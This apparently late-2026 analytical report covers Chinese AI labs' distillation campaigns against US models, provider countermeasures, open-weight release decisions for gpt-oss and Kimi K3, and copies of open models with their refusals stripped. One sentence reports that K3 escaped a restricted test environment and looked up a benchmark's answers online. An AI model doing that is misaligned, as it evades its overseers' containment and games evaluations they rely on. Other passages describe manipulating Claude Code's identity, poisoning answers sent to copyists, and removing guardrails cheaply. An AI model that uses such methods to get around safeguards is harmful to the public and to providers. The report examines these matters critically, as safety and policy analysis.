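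Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of roughly 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month that would be about 22 a day, which a programmer using a coding assistant could easily exceed. If each account had been limited to 100 exchanges in total, the campaigns would have needed 160,000 accounts, which is harder but perhaps still feasible. The same limit would have made the service useless to most paying customers.

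The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer than a thousand, each made over 3,400 exchanges on average. A per-account limit might have caught some of those. It would have been far less effective against the proxy networks, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with traffic from unrelated customers. Anthropic saw the signs of a campaign only when it compared accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing.

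Resellers were central to these campaigns. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the labs bought it from proxy services that resell American models. The US agencies call these services "transfer stations". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they charge a fraction of the official price. When a provider checks a buyer's identity, it is therefore checking the reseller, or whoever lent the reseller a name, and may never identify the lab.

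OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million. Companies therefore use the word "campaign" for operations of very different sizes.

The public was largely unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training. This makes Anthropic's complaint ironic, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent or whether a provider can stop them.

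### What the US agencies allege

In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. On September 8, the NSA (the main US signals intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

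| Company | Period given | American models used | Purpose alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Improving its models' coding, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Improving the reasoning and coding of M2 |
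| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Improving the coding and agentic functions of Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) also includes the details for Z.AI. The agencies describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development and report that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

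The agencies recommend three immediate actions for providers: detecting suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful; and sharing intelligence with other providers, cloud companies and services that pass requests to many models.

The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. Claude 3.7, for instance, came out in February 2025. Three others came out after the stated period: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

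The agencies may have had later versions in mind, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and was still releasing versions of V3 that December, but "mid-2025" would still be wrong. The confusion also weakens the advisory's claim that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, and of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a smaller related model were available in time to contribute. As SecureWorld points out, the agencies offer no estimate of their own. None of this clears DeepSeek, but it suggests that nobody carefully checked the list against the models' release dates.

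Moonshot's list has a different oddity. It includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so Moonshot would have had no access control to evade.

The claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns is an inference. SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic's disclosure. It repeats that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and cites industry reports of proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the 24-hour switch to Moonshot, but Anthropic, which saw the traffic, names MiniMax. The agencies may well have secret intelligence, but treating the two documents as separate confirmations probably still counts some of the evidence twice.

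Kratsios accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Claude Fable for Kimi K3, the open-weight model Moonshot released in July, and of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a new leading model in 15 days would deserve a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (2026). Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) also pointed to a lack of evidence, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

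Xia's reply is convincing against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but less so against the agencies' later claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. Fine-tuning comes at the end of training and takes far less time than the rest, so a company with a nearly finished model and a working data collection system could perhaps have added new data in two weeks. Only Moonshot's or Anthropic's records could show whether Moonshot did so.

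### China's defence and the narrowing gap

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless but mostly defended distillation itself. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called it a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports when journalists asked about them, and attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

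The comparison with American companies is imperfect because many Chinese models have open weights, so a company that distils them can run its own copy and needs no false account. The ministry's reply does not address the resellers or the fraudulent registrations, which are the main complaint. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

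The Reuters review supports part of the American case with evidence from outside the US government and Anthropic. Besides the Shanghai project, Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, scored and refined the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. Chinese companies have developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

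These documents show open, published use of American outputs, which differs from covert campaigns through false accounts. The GPT models in the papers were not the newest by 2026. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. The review establishes that the practice is widespread in China, but not how much of it breaks any rules.

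Sources disagree on how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. The same US official said Washington believes it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's statement that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models is closer to the second view than the agencies' phrase "critical core" is.

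Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that rapid Chinese progress does not show that the restrictions are failing, because some of it was copied. That may be true, but anyone who explains every Chinese advance this way will never find evidence against the policy. Reuters concludes nearly the opposite, that distillation could undercut the restrictions by letting developers build on American work with fewer chips.

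The strongest claim about distillation is probably overstated. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, and a student model can learn only from a teacher model that already exists. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. It better explains how a follower stays a few months behind than how one overtakes. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without data from American models, which only the Chinese companies could do.

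### How well the defences have worked

Providers have four main defences, and the published record allows a rough judgement of each.

Detection has had the clearest success. Anthropic built classifiers that look for distillation patterns, including attempts to draw out reasoning, and tools that spot coordination among large numbers of accounts. These methods or earlier ones found all three campaigns. But MiniMax's campaign passed 13 million exchanges even though Anthropic caught it while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

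Detection should also get harder as copyists adapt. They could hide the repetition that exposed these campaigns by asking varied, natural-looking questions, which the detectors tested by Liu and colleagues struggled to recognise. But providers also see payments and timing, which may be harder to disguise.

Banning an account achieves little if another is ready to replace it. Anthropic says this happened with the proxy networks, which had no single point of failure. Stricter identity checks make each replacement more expensive, and Anthropic has introduced them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. The checks probably help, but the added cost falls first on the reseller, who can spread it over many customers, and a lab willing to pay for 13 million exchanges can presumably pay somewhat more.

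Providers can also let the copyist continue but alter the answers to try to spoil the data they collect. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest shallower reasoning, different but still correct lines of reasoning, and changes of style. They advise providers not to tell the account holder, who would otherwise switch to another account. Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that altering answers does not work against every copying method. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Because the agencies' advice is public, copyists can now know to look for altered answers, and a team that compared answers to the same question from several accounts would have a fair chance of noticing them.

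Each provider sees only its own part of a campaign spread over several services, and sharing intelligence addresses this main weakness. Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and that other companies' observations helped it identify the culprits. SecureWorld objects that competing labs have no established way to do this, and that the advisory names no one to organise it and no legal protection for participants. That seems slightly overstated, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to an analysis from Fudan University. But the forum cannot compel a reseller or a small cloud company to join. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that company defences leave gaps that only governments can fill, and Lawfare found the help promised in the White House's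 April memorandum underwhelming.

The timing of the later allegations is the best available evidence of how well the defences worked overall. Anthropic publicly named Moonshot and described its own countermeasures in February. If the agencies and Xia's dates are both right, Moonshot later took data from a Claude model that did not exist until July. Z.AI, which Anthropic had not named, had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year. The defences therefore did not stop distillation. They may have made it slower or more expensive, but "billions of tokens" and "millions of exchanges" are too vague to show whether traffic rose or fell after February.

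### The cost to honest customers

The signals the agencies recommend watching for are also common among busy, legitimate users. Paganini lists several: one account logging in from many places, use around the clock, a subscription with far more traffic than expected for its price, and a new account that reaches maximum usage immediately. A software company with a shared login and offices on three continents could show all of these on its first day. Paganini warns that companies with many developers may set off false alarms, though a combination of signals is more reliable than any single one.

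Even a good detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones, because honest accounts are far more numerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and that its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be honest. A provider should therefore be reluctant to act on a single automatic judgement.

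How a provider treats flagged customers matters as much as how often it flags them. A customer who is wrongly refused knows it and can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it. A different style or an alternative correct explanation would do little harm, but shallower reasoning about a contract or a medical question could do a lot. SecureWorld observes that once the policy is public, every heavy user has some reason to wonder about the quality of the service. The agencies sensibly want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes, but providers would first have to identify them, and some evaluators test anonymously to see what ordinary customers see.

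The threshold for altering answers therefore matters, and the advisory's summary sets it low, at "suspected" distillation. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes the measure as applying to "high-confidence" cases. The higher threshold is much easier to defend. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would make its outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", which would be better still if they work.

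Identity checks also burden legitimate users. Students, independent security researchers and startup founders are among the people who gain most from cheap access, and they now face more scrutiny because fraudsters posed as them. This burden is probably acceptable if the checks are quick, but it is serious for people who lack the required documents or live in a country the provider distrusts.

### Whether the guardrails are copied too

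Much of the alarm about distillation concerns competition, but Anthropic also raises a safety concern. It says models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. Anthropic offered no test results to support this.

Distillation is likely to lose some of the teacher's safeguards. A student model trained on Claude's answers does not receive the filters around Claude. It could learn Claude's refusals, but only if the training data contains them. A copyist who wants coding skill asks coding questions, which Claude mostly answers, and has good reason to discard the occasional refusal as a wasted query. The student might then learn a lot about programming without learning when to refuse.

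The developer of a distilled model can still add its own refusal training and filters, and DeepSeek's requests to Claude suggest that it was doing something similar for political purposes. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use Claude's censorship-safe replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden topics. Whether a distilled model resists requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks depends largely on how much its developer cares about such requests, as it would if the developer had trained the model without Claude.

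There is little published evidence on Anthropic's claim that good behaviour does not survive distillation. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a paper by Jacob Dang, Brian Xie and Omar Younis, who found that unsafe behaviour in AI agents passed from teacher to student even after they removed every dangerous keyword from the training data. Anyone who distils from an unsafe teacher may therefore not find the problem by inspecting the data. The result concerns unsafe behaviour, so it does not directly test Anthropic's claim. If anything, it suggests that a student can pick up tendencies that are not visible in the examples, and caution might conceivably be one of them.

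The website AI Productivity reports a more direct comparison. A small distilled model called crow-9b wrote working malicious code after a few requests, while another model identified the manipulation and refused. The test used a handful of prompts, and crow-9b may have complied because it was small or because its makers never trained it to refuse. A convincing experiment would measure how often a student model refused harmful requests before and after a skill was distilled into it from a well-guarded teacher. It would also need a second copy of the student, trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, to separate the effect of distillation from that of fine-tuning in general.

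According to Axios, Kratsios warned that distillation can strip away guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". This concern is about political slant, and evidence for it would do little to show whether a model helps people build weapons.

Anthropic's further point that foreign governments could use distilled abilities for military purposes has better support. Reuters examined more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic defence systems, as AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported in August. Missing guardrails are not the main problem in that case, because a military lab that trains its own model decides what the model refuses. It would be unlikely to keep Anthropic's rules against military use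 even if distillation had copied them perfectly.

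## gpt-oss and Kimi K3: two decisions to release weights

A developer can't recall weights once they are published, so it has to judge the danger beforehand. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss, and Moonshot faced it in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a much more capable model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be harmful to see how dangerous it could become. For K3, much of the public evidence came from British and American government testers, who published their results four days before the weights were released.

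### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of earlier open-weight models typically reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, objected that this describes only the released version, which a determined attacker will fine-tune before using. They therefore trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The paper only outlines the method, and OpenAI did not release the altered weights.

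The altered model kept its general abilities but almost never refused unsafe requests. OpenAI had expected this, so it based its case for release on how much harm the model could do without any guardrail.

To judge that, the team used four other models for comparison. One was o3, a hosted OpenAI model. They tested it in biology without its refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The other three were open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

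The harmful training made a clear difference in biology. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered version scored higher than human experts. The altered version still scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was one point ahead of o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind on the rest. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above R1. The altered version was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open-weight model was already at or near the level of gpt-oss before the harmful training.

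The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity, where no version of gpt-oss beat o3. No model, including o3, could complete an attack on any of the five small simulated networks the team built without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program might accept that, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

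OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to attackers but would not significantly advance them, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a more capable model, as High in biology, and it offered that model only through its own service.

The conclusion seems fair for August 2025. The team did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, but this flaw supports the conclusion, because it probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it was. The estimate of the ceiling is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their set-up was simple, and most of their biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The cyber ceiling was also likely to become outdated quickly, because it depended on poor time management,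 which every developer was trying to fix.

### Kimi K3 before its release

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. According to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and trails only the strongest proprietary models overall. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking ability and published the results on July 23, with an update in August.

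*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

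The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the most reliable of them succeeded in seven attempts out of ten.

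One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often K3 would succeed, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%. It does show that K3 can carry out the attack, and a person with a private copy can try again. If the true rate were one in ten, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, though on a real network the early failures might alert someone.

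UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's guardrails "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" or offensive operations. The tests took place before anyone outside Moonshot had the weights and could alter them. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A would-be attacker in July could therefore try a US model, which might refuse, or use K3, which was less capable but would not refuse.

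The assessors called their results preliminary and said that the way K3 was hosted had limited which tests they could run. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The simulated network had a planted route through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave the model its initial access. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access, which does not establish that it could break into a well-defended one.

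The assessment did not cover biology, and it describes no attempt to raise K3's abilities by fine-tuning. OpenAI knew more about gpt-oss's worst case than the public knew about K3's, although K3 was the more capable model. But OpenAI was judging its own product, while neither government body stood to gain from K3's release.

Another outside test showed broadly similar progress. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable over long sessions than the open-weight models the company had tested before. K3 was more consistent than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of the state of an attack and recovering from failed approaches, the general skills that gpt-oss had lacked.

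### The release and Moonshot's position

*Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on July 27. According to The Decoder, they appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with a technical report and parts of Moonshot's infrastructure code. TechInformed adds that they came under a custom licence. Moonshot kept to its release date even though the White House had already accused it of distilling US models on a large scale and, as Lawfare reports, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said sanctions were "on the table".

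Moonshot does not appear to have answered the joint assessment directly. Its clearest public position came three months later with a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed cybersecurity material from the later stages of training but kept general coding. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot also defended the release on the grounds that the model remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, so capability should spread gradually.

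Moonshot also published how much the removal reduced the model's hacking ability, which few developers do. On its own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 scored 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57-point rise over K3. As Maier observes, nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack; much of the ability came with broad training in coding.

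### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI explicitly weighed the marginal risk of gpt-oss, and Moonshot's October statement relies on something similar. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. People who want to cause harm already have other models and other sources of help.
2. The new model would help them only slightly more than those do.
3. Withholding the new model would not take the existing ones away.
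4. A developer should judge a release by the harm it adds, not by all the harm people could do with the model.
5. The benefits of the release outweigh that small addition.

The developer should therefore publish the weights. Let *R*(*S*) be the expected harm when attackers can use everything in the set *S*. The marginal risk of a new model *M* is *R*(*S* with *M* added) − *R*(*S*).

The argument is convincing when *S* already contains an equally capable open-weight model that is just as easy to use. Withholding another one would protect nobody and deprive honest users of an alternative. gpt-oss was in roughly this situation in August 2025.

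It becomes much weaker when *S* contains closed models. An attacker may be unable to get harmful help from a closed model, so releasing a model that only equals it can still add a great deal. The K3 assessment's main finding, that K3 was "significantly below" the leading US models, is therefore only partly reassuring. K3's lead over GLM-5.2, eight points on ExploitBench and six steps on the simulated network, is a better guide to what the release added. OpenAI's comparison with o3 without its refusals has the same problem, because a person outside OpenAI would have had to jailbreak o3 to get that much from it. The comparison was useful mainly because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its danger threshold.

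Attackers can also lose access to closed models. A provider can repair a guardrail, ban users or withdraw the model, which shrinks the set *S*. These measures protect far less if someone has meanwhile published an equivalent open-weight model. The premise that withholding a model takes nothing away from attackers is therefore safe when the alternatives they already have are open models, but not when those alternatives are hosted.

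Models with similar test scores may differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. Finishing an attack once in ten attempts matters more to an attacker than getting six steps further on average. Price also matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July before K3's weights were out, put the price of a long attack run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could buy about 70 runs with it for the price of one with Claude. A model's size can make misuse harder. At one byte per weight, a copy of K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, so most people would have to rent machines or use a hosting company, which might notice what they were doing.

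The most serious weakness appears when developers use the argument repeatedly. Each new release joins *S*, so the next developer measures against a higher baseline. After *n* releases, the total rise in risk is the sum of *n* marginal risks, and a series of acceptable additions can produce an unacceptable total. Suppose a rule allowed each release to beat the best open-weight model by eight points on ExploitBench, the margin between GLM-5.2 and K3. Seven such modest steps would raise the best open-weight score from GLM-5.2's 24% to 80%, above the July average for the top US models.

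Wallace and colleagues gave this warning themselves. They advised developers to consider absolute risk too, in case successive releases push open models to a dangerous level without any one clear jump. The following fifteen months bore out the concern:

| Weights released | Open-weight model | Result on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-oss, after harmful training | Completed no attack without hints |
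| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Step 11 of 32 on average |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32 on average; completed the attack once in ten attempts |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Completed a newer network in three of ten attempts |

The networks differ, so the rows are not directly comparable, but the trend is clear. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match a closed model that Anthropic makes available only to selected users. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 completed the same network in two of ten attempts. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Each success cost about $42. The networks again had no defenders.

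Moonshot arguably kept its promise. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, while two newer OpenAI models did, so K3.1 Pro did not extend the absolute frontier. But the promise is measured against closed models, whose abilities also keep rising, so it would let Moonshot publish nearly anything that a rival had already built and kept behind guardrails.

A developer could solve the problem of the moving baseline by naming in advance a level of ability above which it would not publish weights, whatever its rivals had done. But one developer's restraint achieves little if others publish. Moonshot itself reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the test where K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so deeper cuts might have denied attackers very little. DeepSeek could say much the same about Moonshot, and the public would still be exposed to both models even though each developer would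 be right about its own release.

Only an agreement or a government can keep the baseline low for everyone. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. The draft was still open for comment, and it is unclear how it would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

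The argument's last premise needs the same scrutiny as the others, because a developer that counts only the risk its model adds should also count only the benefits it adds. If several open-weight models are about as dangerous as the new one because they are about as capable, they can already do much of the same good. But benefits and risks do not always grow together, which is the best justification for Moonshot's attempt to make K3.1 Pro much better at general coding without improving its hacking as much.

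### The case for publishing

Research is the least disputed benefit of open weights. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights, and AISI's Model Transparency team relies on such access. Outsiders can also check claims about an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and repeat tests years later on the same version. OpenAI could have found it much harder to apply its worst-case method to the rival models if their weights had been private.

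Open weights help defenders for much the same reasons they help attackers. Moonshot points out that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older, neglected systems. A hospital or a small utility may be unable to send its code to a foreign AI company or pay a specialist to read it. A hosted model might also refuse the job because it resembles an attack. If attackers will have capable models anyway, leaving these organisations without one makes them worse off.

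Open weights also keep prices down and let small companies compete. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American labs' fees. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Dean Ball of OpenAI warns that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". His objection is mainly economic, and customers who now pay less may not share it.

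The remaining benefit is independence. Nobody else can alter, withdraw or raise the price of a model that a company runs on its own machines. Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity, and publishing the weights let other companies offer the model. Political decisions can also cut off access. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Such an order gives companies and governments outside the United States a strong reason to want a model that nobody else can switch off.

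### The case for waiting

The main argument for restraint is that publishing weights cannot be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds them can publish them later, with some months' benefit lost. Testing before release would need to be very thorough to justify an irreversible step, and K3's weights were published eleven days after its launch. Problems can also emerge after release. The weights had been available for weeks when, Constantin reports, K3 escaped from a restricted test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

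The benefits and the risks also fall on different people. A start-up can choose to use K3 to save money, but a company whose network is attacked with K3 had no say in its release and may have been too small to prepare for it.

Many of the reasons for publishing weights still hold if the release is delayed. In the meantime, researchers can get early access under agreement and most ordinary customers can use a hosted version, though neither arrangement makes them fully independent of the provider. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In December, it found that the gap had broadly held. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair flaws before everyone has similar tools. Releasing a model after those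 repairs adds less risk than releasing it before them.

The delay helps only if defenders use it, and many will not. The small organisations that gain most from open-weight models are also among the slowest to install security patches, and few of them have early access to the strongest closed models. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to have abilities like those of today's best closed models in 2027. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the United States should gather its own evidence about Chinese models rather than ban them or ignore their risks. That evidence would be more useful if developers gave testers the weights for a fixed period before release, long enough to fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did, and to test biology as well as hacking.

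## Copies of open models with their guardrails removed

OpenAI assumed an attacker would strip the refusals from gpt-oss before using it. Many people already do this to open-weight models. Editing a model's weights directly or training it further can remove refusals cheaply, and anyone can download copies that others have altered. Several groups have measured how readily these copies comply with harmful requests. There is less evidence on whether the answers are correct, and very little on whether a person could act on them.

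### How common the copies are

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported in May that the main model-hosting site listed over 6,000 copies whose guardrails had been removed by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but this includes copies under other labels, so the two figures cannot be used to measure growth between May and July.

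The developer of one guardrail-removal tool told the *Financial Times* that people had used it to make more than 3,500 copies, which had been downloaded 13 million times, in an investigation republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Downloads don't show how many people use the copies, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Nobody can count the users directly, because the copies run on private machines without an internet connection.

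Removing guardrails used to take expertise, but the newspaper's journalists stripped them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's developer said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model that Z.AI released in August 2026. That is more than a casual user would spend, but once one person has paid it and shared the result, everyone else can download it.

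### Whether the copies comply

The *Financial Times* ran its tests with Alice, a company that sells AI security testing. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. These examples don't show how often altered models comply, but Alice had published its own figures in April. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes how the company altered six models and compared their responses with the originals' on 110 dangerous requests covering biological weapons, chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The originals consistently refused, while the altered copies complied with 96% to 100% of requests.

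Orr concludes that the strength of a model's original refusal training has no effect on how well its guardrails resist removal. One model did go from refusing everything to refusing nothing. But the test can hardly show differences between the six copies when they all score close to 100%, and it would miss a model whose guardrails took longer to remove. Google told the newspaper that removal was a "known technical challenge facing all open models", which nearly concedes the main point.

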